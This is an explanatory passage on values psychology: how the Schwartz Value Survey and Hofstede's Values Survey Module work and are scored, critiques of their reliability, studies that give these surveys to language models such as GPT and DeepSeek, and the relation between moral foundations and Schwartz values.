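In the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), respondents directly rate how important values are to them. Each value is named and briefly explained, as in "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)". Before rating a list, respondents choose its most and least important values, which serve as reference points for the rest. The scale has seven levels of positive importance but only one for opposition, because people in early tests rated most values as at least mildly important.

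Each value's score is the average rating of its items, but some items don't count towards any score. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used 45 items and left out others, including "healthy", "true friendship" and "meaning in life", because their meaning varied too much between cultures.

Some people find it hard to rate abstract words, and Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) report that the method worked less well with adolescents and people with less education. The method also assumes that people have already put their values into words and can report them accurately. Schwartz therefore developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ), which uses short portraits of people that never mention values. Respondents only have to judge how much each person is like them, as they often do in everyday life. Using a second method also tested the theory, because if the circle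 had appeared only with the SVS, it might have been a product of that survey.

| Questionnaire | Sample item | Scale | Average alpha for the ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVS, 57 items | "PLEASURE (gratification of desires)", for hedonism | −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance) | .61 |
| PVQ-40, 40 portraits | "It is important to him to be rich", plus a sentence about wanting money and expensive things, for power | 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) | .64 |
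| PVQ-RR, 57 portraits | "It is important to her to care for nature", for universalism–nature | 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) | .77 |

The PVQ-40 measures each of the ten original values with three to six portraits. Most of its portraits have two sentences, and respondents sometimes wanted to give each sentence a different answer. The PVQ-RR has one sentence per portrait and three portraits for each of the 19 values. Both come in male and female versions, so that respondents compare themselves with someone of their own gender.

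The survey deliberately asks how much the described person is like the respondent, rather than how much the respondent is like that person. Schwartz and Cieciuch explain that starting from the portrait keeps attention on the described person's goals, the only thing the portrait reveals. Respondents who started from themselves might instead think about their job, looks or temperament.

### Centring

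Centring, the correction for a habit of giving high or low ratings throughout, uses this formula:

centred score = raw score for the value − mean of all the respondent's ratings

Suppose Carla fills in a PVQ and scores 5.6 on benevolence and 3.1 on power, and her ratings average 4.6 across all the portraits. David has the same priorities, but his scores are all 0.8 lower.

| | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
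| Benevolence, raw | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Power, raw | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Mean of all ratings | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence, centred | 5.6 − 4.6 = **+1.0** | 4.8 − 3.8 = **+1.0** |
| Power, centred | 3.1 − 4.6 = **−1.5** | 2.3 − 3.8 = **−1.5** |

David seems to care less than Carla about other people if we compare their raw scores, but their centred scores are identical. Centring removes any constant difference d between two people's scores, because (raw score − d) − (mean − d) = raw score − mean.

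A centred score shows how important a value is compared with the respondent's other values. David's −1.5 means that he rates power well below his own average, but he would get the same score whether he cared mildly or passionately about his values in general. If he cares less than Carla about everything, centring removes a real difference between them. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, show that a person's mean rating can be informative, although researchers usually treat it as a habit of answering and discard it.

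Centring also does not correct every answering habit. If Emma has Carla's priorities but avoids the ends of the scale, so her ratings are only half as far from her mean, she gets +0.5 and −0.75. Her values are in the same order as Carla's but look less pronounced. Ben, the imaginary respondent who answered 5 to everything on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, would get zero for every value if he did the same here, which would at least make it obvious that his answers contain no priorities.

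### Evidence for the circle across cultures

Researchers usually test the circle with multidimensional scaling, which places two values close together on a map if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly too. They then check whether the values appear around the map in the predicted order.

Schwartz reports that data from 67 nations support the ten-value circle. Schwartz and Cieciuch ran the largest test of the PVQ-RR, in which 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups answered in 32 language versions. On a map that gave each group equal weight, all 19 values appeared in the predicted order. The separate maps for 40 of the 49 groups closely matched this one on both dimensions, while those for Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match on one dimension. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that attempts to validate the theory in China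 have had inconsistent results.

In an earlier study, Schwartz and colleagues gave a forerunner of the PVQ-RR to 6,059 people in 10 countries. Benevolence and universalism swapped their predicted positions in essentially all 15 samples, with benevolence next to self-direction and universalism nearer to conformity. The same swap had occurred in about half of the earlier PVQ samples.

The predicted order reappeared in the 49-group study, but it is hard to know why, because both the questionnaire and the analysis had changed since the 2012 study. The earlier analysis used raw ratings of individual items, while the later one used centred scores for whole values. The evidence for the four groups is stronger than the evidence for the order within them. In 2012, all 19 values fell within the expected group in every sample.

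The circle is based on correlations across many people, so an individual's priorities may not fit together in the same way. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2015) tested this on individual adults and found the same structure, with hardly anyone giving high importance to opposing values. This result is more useful for comparison with a language model because the model is a single respondent, which may or may not reproduce the circle.

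### The common human ranking

People disagree about values less than one might expect. Schwartz and Bardi collected SVS ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 nations, and from teachers in 56 nations and students in 54. The table shows average scores, centred so that each sample's overall average was about 4.

| Value | Adults, 13 nations | Students, 54 nations | American students |
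|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.59 | 4.70 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.58 | 4.37 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.25 | 3.77 |
| Security | 4.38 | 3.99 | 3.86 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.54 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.82 | 4.52 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 3.43 | 3.53 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 2.73 | 2.87 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.67 |

To measure agreement, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ten scores with the average scores of the other nations. The mean correlation was .92 for the representative samples, .90 for teachers and .91 for students. The lowest correlation among the 13 representative samples was .80, for Chile.

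African samples were the main exception. Their mean correlation was .80 for teachers and .73 for students, and the correlation for students in Uganda was only .57. All the black African samples put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not distinguish several of the ten values, so part of the disagreement may come from the survey. But the African samples resembled one another closely, which random answers would not explain.

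The ranking could depend on which items were in the survey. To check this, Schwartz and Bardi randomly split each value's items in half 20 times. The scores from the two halves had an average correlation of .82 after a correction for length. Portraits give a similar ranking. In the 49-group PVQ-RR study, the median centred scores were +0.79 for benevolence–caring and +0.73 for benevolence–dependability, but −1.33 for power over resources and −1.40 for power over people.

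Respondents may also put benevolence first because it sounds good. Schwartz and Bardi cite research from Finland and Israel in which people who tended to present themselves favourably were no more likely to rate the socially approved values highly. This suggests that differences between individuals' ratings don't come from some people trying harder to look good. It's weaker evidence that the average ratings are accurate, since nearly everyone might play down an interest in power to about the same extent.

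Schwartz and Bardi's tentative explanation is that groups teach the values they need. Families and communities can't last unless their members cooperate, so children learn benevolence early and often. Groups also need people who work hard and solve problems, which favours self-direction. Groups can tolerate some self-interest as long as it doesn't harm them, but a desire to dominate others is the kind most likely to do so.

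American students rank benevolence first and power last, as students do almost everywhere. But they care much more than other students about pleasure and achievement, and much less about universalism. They also give power slightly more weight than the average student does, even though they rank it last. A language model that ranks benevolence first and power last likewise only matches the usual human order. To find out whether its priorities are unusual, researchers have to compare its score on each value with a human baseline.

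Schwartz and Cieciuch found that most PVQ-RR items measure the same values across the 49 groups, so researchers can compare rankings and correlations between countries. But comparing average scores requires stricter measurement invariance, which Schwartz and Cieciuch did not find, so their study gives no national norms.

### Can people tell neighbouring values apart?

Critics object that some of the ten values can't be told apart in the data. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes several studies of the 21-portrait version in the European Social Survey, in which researchers could identify only seven values. They had to merge pairs of neighbouring values because people's answers about them were too closely related. If conformity and tradition can't be separated statistically, the survey gives little support for a claim that someone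 values tradition but not conformity.

Schwartz replies that the theory predicts this, because neighbouring values on a continuous circle blend into each other. The older questionnaires made them even harder to separate by using varied items for each broad value. Schwartz and colleagues expected narrower values with more similar items to be easier to separate, and the evidence mostly supports this. Schwartz reports that all ten values occupied separate regions of the map in 30% of SVS samples, 44% of PVQ-40 samples and 80% of PVQ-RR samples. All 19 narrower values did so in 65% of the PVQ-RR samples.

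Some of the 19 values are still measured poorly. In the 49-group study, the three humility items had an alpha above .60 in only four groups, and the personal security items did in only 16. Achievement, dominance and resources were three clearly distinct values in 22 groups, but in the rest only after the researchers adjusted the statistical model. The model tended to fit worse in less developed countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people may have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest where resources are scarce.

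But if the divisions are arbitrary, a failure to separate two neighbouring values can never count against Schwartz's theory, much as an omission need not count against Moral Foundations Theory because a foundation can be added. Finding values in the wrong order, such as power beside universalism, could refute Schwartz's theory. The reversal of benevolence and universalism is therefore a more serious problem than any merger of neighbours, even though both values belong to self-transcendence. When reading a profile, it is safer to trust differences between opposite sides of the circle than differences between neighbours.

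### Does centring create the conflicts?

Centring poses a mathematical problem. A respondent's centred ratings always add up to zero, so if some are above zero, others have to be below it. This produces negative correlations even between values that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose that k values are unrelated and equally variable, with variance s², and that each counts equally towards the mean. After centring, each value has variance s²(1 − 1/k), and each pair has covariance −s²/k. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

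r = −1/(k − 1)

Centring alone produces an average correlation of only −.06 among 19 values and −.11 among ten, but −.33 among the four higher-order groups. If a researcher centres four group scores and finds that self-enhancement correlates −.33 with self-transcendence, the centring alone may have produced that correlation.

But the formula gives the same correlation for every pair, so in this simple case centring can't explain why some values end up as neighbours and others as opposites. The circle also appears without centring. Schwartz and colleagues used raw ratings for their maps in 2012 and still found it, apart from the reversal. Borg and Bardi compared the two methods and found that centring makes the map rounder and improves its fit. They also recovered the circle from raw ratings, using a model with one extra dimension that corresponded to people's mean ratings.

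Correlations with outside variables need more care. Because centred ratings add up to zero, if some values correlate positively with cooperation, others must correlate negatively. The ten correlations with cooperation in the earlier table, which Schwartz had corrected for differences in scale use, add up to −.01. Their order is a real finding, but centring guaranteed that some would be negative. The −.37 for power could mean that wanting power makes people less cooperative. It could also arise partly because cooperative people rate benevolence and universalism so highly that power falls further below their average.

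Running the analysis with both centred and raw scores helps to tell these apart. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* used centred PVQ-RR scores for its main tests and repeated them with raw scores. A more direct solution is to ask people to weigh one value against another. Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues point out in *On the relative importance of personal values* that the usual questionnaires, which collect separate ratings, never do this, and they used computerised comparisons between pairs of values instead.

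## Hofstede's Values Survey Module and its use on language models

Between 1967 and 1973, IBM surveyed its employees in more than 70 countries. Geert Hofstede compared the answers from 40 of the company's national subsidiaries, using employees in the same seven kinds of job so that nationality was the main difference between the groups. IBM had not written the survey to compare cultures. Hofstede selected the useful questions afterwards (Gerlach and Eriksson, 2021, *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*).

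Hofstede's 1980 book, *Culture's Consequences*, described countries on four dimensions. A fifth, long-term orientation, came later from a survey of Chinese values by Michael Harris Bond, a researcher in Hong Kong. A sixth, indulgence, came from World Values Survey data on happiness, freedom and leisure. The current questionnaire, VSM 2013, has four questions for each of the six dimensions and another six on the respondent's gender, age, education, job, nationality and nationality at birth.

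| Dimension | What a high score means | What its four questions cover |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Less powerful people expect and accept unequal power | Being consulted by one's boss, respecting one's boss, fear of contradicting a boss, having two bosses |
| Individualism | People look after themselves and their immediate families | Job security, time for personal life, a job that family and friends respect, interesting work |
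| Masculinity | Society prizes achievement, assertiveness and material success | Pleasant colleagues, recognition, a desirable area to live in, promotion |
| Uncertainty avoidance | People feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations | Health, nervousness, managers who lack answers, breaking company rules |
| Long-term orientation | Society encourages thrift and education as preparation for the future | Helping a friend, thrift, national pride, persistence |
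| Indulgence | People are free to enjoy life and have fun | Free time, moderation, happiness, being prevented from doing what one wants |

Some of these questions, such as the one on health, have no obvious connection with their dimension. Gerlach and Eriksson object that researchers' usual interpretations of the dimensions go far beyond what the questions cover.

### Calculating a power distance score

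The formula for power distance is

power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

where each m is a sample's average answer to the question with that number, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses. Here are two invented samples.

| Question | Sample A | Sample B |
|---|---|---|
| m07: being consulted by one's boss (1 = of utmost importance) | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| m02: having a boss one can respect (1 = of utmost importance) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
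| m20: subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss (5 = always) | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| m23: nobody should have two bosses (1 = strongly agree) | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Sample A: 35(0.6) + 25(1.0) + C = 46 + C

Sample B: 35(−0.2) + 25(−0.4) + C = −17 + C

People in sample A care less about being consulted and see more fear of bosses, so their score is higher. The samples score 66 and 3 if C is 20, and 96 and 33 if C is 50. The difference is 63 points either way, and it is the only part of the result that comes from the answers alone. The Culture Factor, a consultancy that publishes country scores, says in its *Frequently asked questions* that "Without comparison, a country score is meaningless."

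Ben, the imaginary respondent who answers 5 to everything, would score exactly C, the researcher's constant, on power distance. The other five formulas have the same structure, so he would score only the constant on those dimensions too.

The formula also magnifies small changes. Changing one answer from 2 to 3 can move a person's power distance score by 35 points. The lowest and highest possible scores are 480 points apart, although *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes the weights as putting the answers on a scale from 0 to 100. National averages vary much less, but a few have fallen outside that scale. Geert Hofstede BV's *Dimension data matrix* records that Malaysia and Slovakia both scored 104 on power distance until the company lowered both scores to 100 in 2014.

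### Why the samples have to match

The module is not designed for individuals. Because researchers often ignore this, Gert Jan Hofstede, Geert's son, asked readers to "please, please spread the message" in *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian* (2018), a post on the official website. Brewer and Venaik found the same mistake in research and teaching in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions* (2012).

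Matching matters even when the samples are large. For instance, women score lower on masculinity than men on average, so a sample with more women could make a country look less masculine than it is.

Hofstede gives the example of two researchers who surveyed 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They compared the students' scores with those of IBM employees in Arab countries around 1970 and were surprised that the two did not agree. Hofstede replied that only similar scores should have surprised them, because the groups differed in much more than nationality. New samples usually reproduce the differences between countries, but researchers can't expect them to reproduce the published scores.

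A language model's score is hard to interpret for the same reason. Researchers can't match a model with IBM's employees by age, job or nationality because it has none of these, so the distance between its score and America's published score could come from many things besides culture. They can more safely compare two models, or one model under two sets of instructions, because they can keep everything else the same, though a difference between two models still need not be cultural.

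### Early studies of language models

*Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) mentions two earlier uses of Hofstede's survey. Arora and colleagues (2022) gave it to multilingual models as fill-in-the-blank sentences, and Cao and colleagues (2023) used it to check how closely ChatGPT matched American culture in several languages.

Masoud and colleagues themselves gave VSM 2013 to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, averaging five runs. They didn't have the constants needed to compare exact scores with Hofstede's, so they compared rankings of the United States, China and the Arab countries. For each dimension they calculated Kendall's tau, which, leaving ties aside, is

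τ = (pairs of countries in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

When the researchers asked the models in English to answer as a person from each country, the average tau over the dimensions was .11 for GPT-4, −.39 for GPT-3.5 and −.73 for Llama 2. Random rankings would average zero. GPT-4 did best, as the researchers concluded, but each tau is based on only three pairs of countries, and an average of .11 is no real evidence that GPT-4 could rank the countries correctly.

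A single answer could also change a score greatly. A version of Llama 2 with further training in Chinese answered that Chinese people are "never" happy, while the English version answered "usually". The indulgence formula gives the happiness question a weight of 40, so this one difference moves the score by 120 points on a scale meant to run from 0 to 100.

*CulturePark* (2024) used the survey to test its developers' own models, which they had trained on cross-cultural material. They told each model that it was "a culture chatbot that knows culture very well", chose constants that brought the answers closer to Hofstede's data, and then measured the distance from his scores. Their models came much closer to his scores than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did. However, with this instruction, the test measures a model's knowledge of other cultures more than its own values, and choosing the constants this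 way reduces the distance being measured.

### DeepSeek and GPT models in 2025

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four from OpenAI. They tested each model in six conditions, using English or simplified Chinese and telling the model that it was an average person, an average person from the United States or an average person from China.

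The manual for VSM 2013 sets a minimum of 20 respondents per sample. Luther and Brown note that neither Masoud and colleagues nor *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* met this minimum. To meet it themselves, they ran the 24 questions 20 times in each condition and treated the results as a population of 20 people. With six models and six conditions, this came to 17,280 prompts. They set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to 2 to imitate the variety of a real population. This did not always work, as DeepSeek-V3 scored exactly 57.5 on uncertainty avoidance in all six conditions, which is very unlikely unless its answers to the four questions on that dimension hardly varied.

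Luther and Brown also changed many questions from "you" to "the average person" so that the models would not refuse to answer. The models' answers to those questions therefore describe other people rather than the models themselves.

To compare a model with a country, Luther and Brown added up the distances between the model's and the country's scores on the six dimensions. They called a total of 90 or less a strong alignment and a total between 90 and 120 a soft one.

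| Model, asked in English with no nationality | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.5 | 298.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.25 | 245.25 |
| GPT-5 | 76.75 | 222.75 |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 | 215.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 155 | 240 |
| GPT-4 | 191.75 | 127.75 |

Only GPT-4 was closer to China. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States in every condition. DeepSeek-V3 had the study's closest match to the United States, with a distance of 63.25, when it answered in Chinese as a Chinese person. Only GPT-4.1 aligned strongly with China, with a distance of 89.25, when it answered in Chinese with no nationality specified.

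Changing the questions from English to Chinese reduced the models' combined distance from China by 15.2%. Keeping the questions in English but asking for a Chinese person's answers reduced it by 29.8%. Asking in English for an American's answers increased the distance from the United States by 4.2%, probably because most of the models were already close.

These distances depend on the constants. Luther and Brown chose each constant so that the scores from all 36 conditions ran from 0 to 100 or, if they covered a different range, had their midpoint at 50. The masculinity scores ran from 15 to 85, so a constant 15 points higher would also have kept them between 0 and 100. With the same answers, GPT-5's distance from the United States would then have risen to 91.75, which no longer counts as strong, and DeepSeek-V3's would have fallen to 53.5.

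The distances also depend on which country scores are used. They match the older American scores, which include 91 for individualism. The Culture Factor lowered that score considerably in 2023, partly because IBM's American sample had been mostly white. DeepSeek-V3 scored 95.5, so a lower American score would put it further from the United States on individualism.

Comparing two conditions avoids the problem of the constants, which cancel out. The table shows GPT-5's scores as a Chinese person minus its scores as an American, both in English, and the same difference for the country scores that Luther and Brown used.

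| Dimension | China minus United States, published scores | China minus United States, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +40 | +80 |
| Individualism | −71 | −93 |
| Masculinity | +4 | −7 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −16 | +51 |
| Long-term orientation | +61 | −3 |
| Indulgence | −44 | −117 |

GPT-5 exaggerated the differences in power distance, individualism and indulgence, much as a national stereotype would. It missed the large difference in long-term orientation and reversed the one in uncertainty avoidance. In English, all six models correctly made the Chinese person less individualist and less indulgent than the American, but five wrongly made the Chinese person more uncertainty-avoiding. The models' largest gap in long-term orientation was 22 points, far smaller than the published difference.

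### Does the module measure culture well?

The models' errors may partly come from the questionnaire. Gerlach and Eriksson gave three of its scales to 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. They calculated alpha from country averages, as the module requires.

| Scale | Alpha, all participants | Alpha, women students aged 18 to 28 | Correlation with published country scores |
|---|---|---|---|
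| Individualism | .04 | .13 | .23 |
| Power distance | −.71 | −.34 | .17 |
| Indulgence | .31 | .37 | .28 |

Alpha is usually expected to be at least .70. The negative values for power distance mean that countries scoring high on some of its questions tended to score low on others, so the answers partly cancelled out. Limiting the analysis to young female students, who were better matched, helped only a little. The samples don't seem to be the problem, because their answers on another set of values, about autonomy, correlated .65 with those of the World Values Survey's representative samples. Minkov and Kaasa (2021) separately failed to replicate masculinity and uncertainty avoidance.

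Hofstede had already faced similar criticism of the 1994 version. He blamed poorly matched samples and argued that the scales must be reliable because outside evidence had shown the country scores to be valid. In *Dimensions do not exist* (2002), he wrote that most of his 1980 book consisted of such evidence, including other international surveys and national statistics. One early check, on people at the Swiss business school IMEDE, confirmed that nationality explained a significant part of the differences he had found within IBM.

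Independent evidence supports this defence. Taras and colleagues (2012) combined many later studies and found that they matched Hofstede's original country differences fairly well, although the match had weakened over time. Gerlach and Eriksson accept this finding but warn that studies with contrary results may have been harder to publish.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The outside evidence supports Hofstede's country scores, many of which came from the IBM surveys. It gives much less support to the 24 questions in VSM 2013, most of which were not in the original scales. Of the four power distance questions, only the one about having two bosses closely resembles an original question, and it also agreed best with the published scores (.54).

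Studies of language models usually give a model the VSM 2013 questions and compare its answers with Hofstede's older country scores. If people's answers to these questions barely correlate with those scores, a model could answer exactly as Americans do and still score far from the published American figures. Answers from people who took VSM 2013 would be a fairer human baseline. Gerlach and Eriksson have made such data public for 57 countries, but only for three of the six dimensions.

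## How moral foundations and Schwartz values are related in people

Moral Foundations Theory and Schwartz's theory cover much of the same ground, so people's scores on the two should correlate to some extent. *Varieties of Values* (Jung and Clifford, 2024) sorts the foundations and values by the kind of cooperation they support. The individualizing foundations and the self-transcendence values support cooperation with people in general, while the binding foundations and the conservation values support cooperation within one's own group. Schwartz's remaining values are mainly about oneself and have no corresponding foundation.

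Single items match less closely. The table draws on the wording of the MFQ and the PVQ-40 in Jung and Clifford's *Online Appendix for "Varieties of Values"*.

| Foundation | Closest Schwartz values | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Benevolence, universalism | Benevolence concerns people one is close to, while care extends to strangers and animals |
| Fairness | Universalism | Universalism also covers nature and understanding people who are different |
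| Loyalty | Security, conformity | Security includes a safe country, but loyalty to friends counts towards benevolence |
| Authority | Conformity, tradition | Conformity also includes being polite and not irritating others |
| Sanctity | Tradition | Tradition covers religious duty but not chastity or disgust |

Loyalty fits the map worst. Someone who always stands by their friends scores higher on both a binding foundation in the MFQ and a self-transcendence value in the PVQ-40, although these belong to different halves of the map.

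Moral Foundations Theory has no foundation for achievement, power, hedonism or stimulation. Self-direction is close to liberty, which the MFQ does not measure. Schwartz's list has no separate value for sanctity. The PVQ-40 covers religious practice under tradition and cleanliness under security, but no item covers objecting to harmless acts because they are disgusting. Fairness also has no separate value, because equal treatment is only one part of universalism. None of the 40 portraits is about rewarding people according to merit, so proportionality, which the MFQ-2 added, has no counterpart.

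*An Integration of Constructs that Account for Moral Actions* looked for such gaps statistically. Two samples of people completed tests of moral foundations, Schwartz values and character strengths, and four broad components accounted for the pattern in their answers: universal caring, self-expansion, preservation and self-control. Three of the four revealed a gap in at least one framework. Self-expansion is presumably a gap in Moral Foundations Theory, which doesn't cover ambition or excitement.

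### How the scores go together

The psychologist Gilad Feldman conducted a meta-analysis of five large cross-cultural samples, totaling 32,492 people, to examine how moral foundations scores relate to Schwartz value scores. People's scores on self-transcendence versus self-enhancement correlated with their scores on the individualizing foundations, and their scores on conservation versus openness to change correlated with their scores on the binding foundations.

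The correlations also rose and fell around the value circle in a wave, as Schwartz's theory predicts. In an idealised form, the wave is

r(θ) = m + a cos(θ − θ₀)

where r(θ) is a foundation's correlation with the value at angle θ on the circle, θ₀ is the angle at which the correlation is highest, a is the height of the wave, and m is the average correlation with all the values. Suppose that care peaks between benevolence and universalism, with a = .3 and m = 0. (These numbers are invented.) Its correlation would then be .3 at the peak, zero a quarter of the way around and −.3 on the opposite side, near achievement and power. A care score would therefore help to predict how much someone wants power, even though no care item mentions it. It would say almost nothing about whether that person prefers openness or conservation.

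An earlier meta-analysis, *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality?*, used social attitudes to represent the foundations and found much the same pairing. Attitudes about care and fairness varied with how people weighed their own interests against those of others, while attitudes about authority and purity varied with how they weighed openness against conservation. Attitudes towards one's own group depended on the country as much as on personal motives, which is another sign that loyalty has no fixed place on the circle.

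*Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) compares libertarians with liberals and conservatives on both the MFQ and the SVS. Among American visitors to a research website, 8,539 libertarians took the MFQ and 1,213 took the SVS. The table shows how many standard deviations the libertarians' average was above or below the averages of liberals and conservatives, which puts the two tests on a common scale.

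| Foundation or value | Libertarians compared with liberals | Libertarians compared with conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −1.15 | −0.34 |
| Benevolence | −0.62 | −0.50 |
| Fairness | −0.96 | +0.08 |
| Universalism | −1.06 | +0.12 |
| Loyalty | +0.13 | −1.05 |
| Authority | +0.06 | −1.42 |
| Sanctity | −0.02 | −1.57 |
| Conformity | −0.08 | −1.04 |
| Tradition | −0.16 | −1.15 |
| Security | −0.08 | −0.79 |
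| Self-direction | +0.27 | +0.61 |

Fairness and universalism have almost the same scores here. Care is similar to universalism in the first column and to benevolence in the second, which would make sense if it combines concern for strangers with concern for people close to us. The three conservation values show the same pattern as the binding foundations, though the pattern is weaker for security. These are group averages, so two scores that match here could match less well within each group.

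On the MFQ, libertarians appear to have rather few moral concerns, but on the SVS they gave self-direction a higher average rating than either of the other groups did. Iyer and colleagues also wrote new items about liberty in the style of the MFQ, and libertarians scored highest on those. Their low scores on the five foundations were therefore partly due to the MFQ's lack of a liberty scale.

*Religious Moral Righteousness Over Care* (Saroglou and Craninx, 2020) combined 45 studies of religiosity and moral foundations. Religiosity had an average correlation of only .09 with care and −.02 with fairness. Its correlations with the binding foundations were two to five times as large as its correlation with care. Studies using Schwartz's values found a similar pattern. Religiosity was weakly related to benevolence, unrelated to universalism and much more strongly related to tradition and conformity.

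But the Schwartz studies also found that religious people give little weight to hedonism. This link was the strongest after the one with tradition, and the MFQ has no item that could have revealed it. Based on the foundations alone, religious people seem to have a wider morality than others. Saroglou and Craninx conclude from the values that this morality also restricts pleasure and independence.

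Some of the agreement between the tests comes from items about religion in both. The MFQ's sanctity scale mentions God, and the SVS's tradition score includes "devout", so a religious person scores higher on both almost by definition. In Saroglou and Craninx's own research, religiosity correlated .45 with sanctity when the God item was included and .32 in studies that left it out.

Feldman also tested whether each framework still helps once researchers know a person's scores on the other. The usual method is to predict an outcome from one set of scores, add the second set and see how much more of the variation the prediction explains:

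gain = R²(foundations and values) − R²(foundations alone)

R² is the share of the differences between people that the prediction accounts for. Researchers then repeat the calculation in the other direction, starting from values alone. Feldman found that each framework helped predict moral attitudes, moral behaviour and differences between individuals beyond what the other could predict. If the two tests had measured the same thing, adding the second should have improved the prediction little more than adding extra items to the first.

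### Twins and outside raters

A person who tends to agree with everything will do so on both questionnaires, which can make two traits look more closely related than they are. *Basic value orientations and moral foundations* (Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) dealt with this by also collecting ratings from informants. If a woman's own answers show high conservation and an informant rates her high on the binding foundations, her answering habits can't explain the agreement.

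The study used self-ratings and informants' ratings for 924 participants. The researchers, who included Schwartz, expected conservation to converge with the binding foundations and self-transcendence with the individualizing ones. Conservation and the binding foundations converged only partly. Self-transcendence and the individualizing foundations were structurally different, so a score on one is a poor substitute for a score on the other.

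One possible reason is that almost everyone endorses care and fairness, including people who also want success and power. Suppose two people both rate cruelty as extremely relevant to right and wrong, but one scores 5 on self-transcendence and 2 on self-enhancement, while the other scores 5 on both. Subtracting self-enhancement from self-transcendence gives +3 for the first person and 0 for the second, yet their care scores can be identical. The contrast between conservation and openness may not have this problem, because people who prize openness often do reject sanctity and authority, as the libertarians did.

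The researchers also analysed self-ratings from 555 pairs of twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that one twin's conservation score predicts the other twin's binding score better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs. Some of the same genetic differences then probably influence both scores. In the simplest version of the calculation,

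genetic part of the link = 2 × (correlation across identical twins − correlation across fraternal twins)

If the correlations were .30 and .18, for example, the genetic part would be .24. This assumes that growing up as identical twins does not in itself make two people's values more alike.

*Beyond culture and the family*, a review of twin studies, found that identical twins resembled each other more than fraternal twins on most values in most studies, so there is some genetic influence on values that moral foundations could share. Zapko-Willmes and colleagues found a substantial genetic overlap between conservation and the binding foundations, as well as distinct genetic influences. Self-transcendence and the individualizing foundations were also genetically linked, despite their structural difference. Different traits can share genetic influences. For example, some of the genes that make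 people taller also make them heavier. An inherited tendency to feel for others might likewise raise both self-transcendence and individualizing scores without making them measures of the same thing.

The two tests gave different results in a study of real behaviour, kidney donation. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, gave both tests to 61 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and to 58 similar people who had not. They predicted that donors would score higher on care, fairness, benevolence and universalism, but only care distinguished the groups. Each extra point on care multiplied the odds that a person was a donor by 2.17. The figures for benevolence and universalism were 1.00 and 1.02, practically no difference.

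Schwartz's benevolence is concern for people one is close to, so it doesn't cover a donor's help to a stranger. Universalism includes concern for strangers but mixes it with tolerance and concern for nature. That may be why the care items distinguished the donors. But the samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for care (1.08 to 4.34) overlapped the one for benevolence (0.55 to 1.80). A larger study could find that both tests distinguish donors, or that neither does.

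### Which values do Americans see as moral?

Jung and Clifford surveyed 863 Americans from a nationally representative panel to find out whether people regard these values as moral, which the correlations don't show. The survey used 102 statements covering 21 values: Schwartz's ten, the five foundations and six political values, such as limited government. Each respondent said how much they agreed with six randomly chosen statements, each about a different value. They then rated how closely each answer was connected to their "fundamental beliefs about right and wrong", from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

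The table shows the average moral rating among people who agreed with the statements. It leaves out the political values.

| Value | Framework | Average moral rating |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Moral foundations | 4.25 |
| Fairness | Moral foundations | 4.18 |
| Universalism | Schwartz | 4.02 |
| Conformity | Schwartz | 4.02 |
| Benevolence | Schwartz | 3.98 |
| Sanctity | Moral foundations | 3.90 |
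| Loyalty | Moral foundations | 3.78 |
| Tradition | Schwartz | 3.63 |
| Authority | Moral foundations | 3.53 |
| Security | Schwartz | 3.47 |
| Self-direction | Schwartz | 3.46 |
| Hedonism | Schwartz | 3.15 |
| Achievement, stimulation | Schwartz | Between 2.92 and 3.15 |
| Power | Schwartz | 2.92 |

The foundations averaged 3.95 and Schwartz's values 3.58, but Schwartz's values differ from one another by much more than this gap. Americans see universalism, conformity and benevolence as about as moral as the foundations. They see hedonism, achievement, stimulation and power more as matters of taste. A Schwartz profile is therefore only partly a moral profile. A rise in a respondent's achievement score reflects a change in their ambitions, but not necessarily in their morals.

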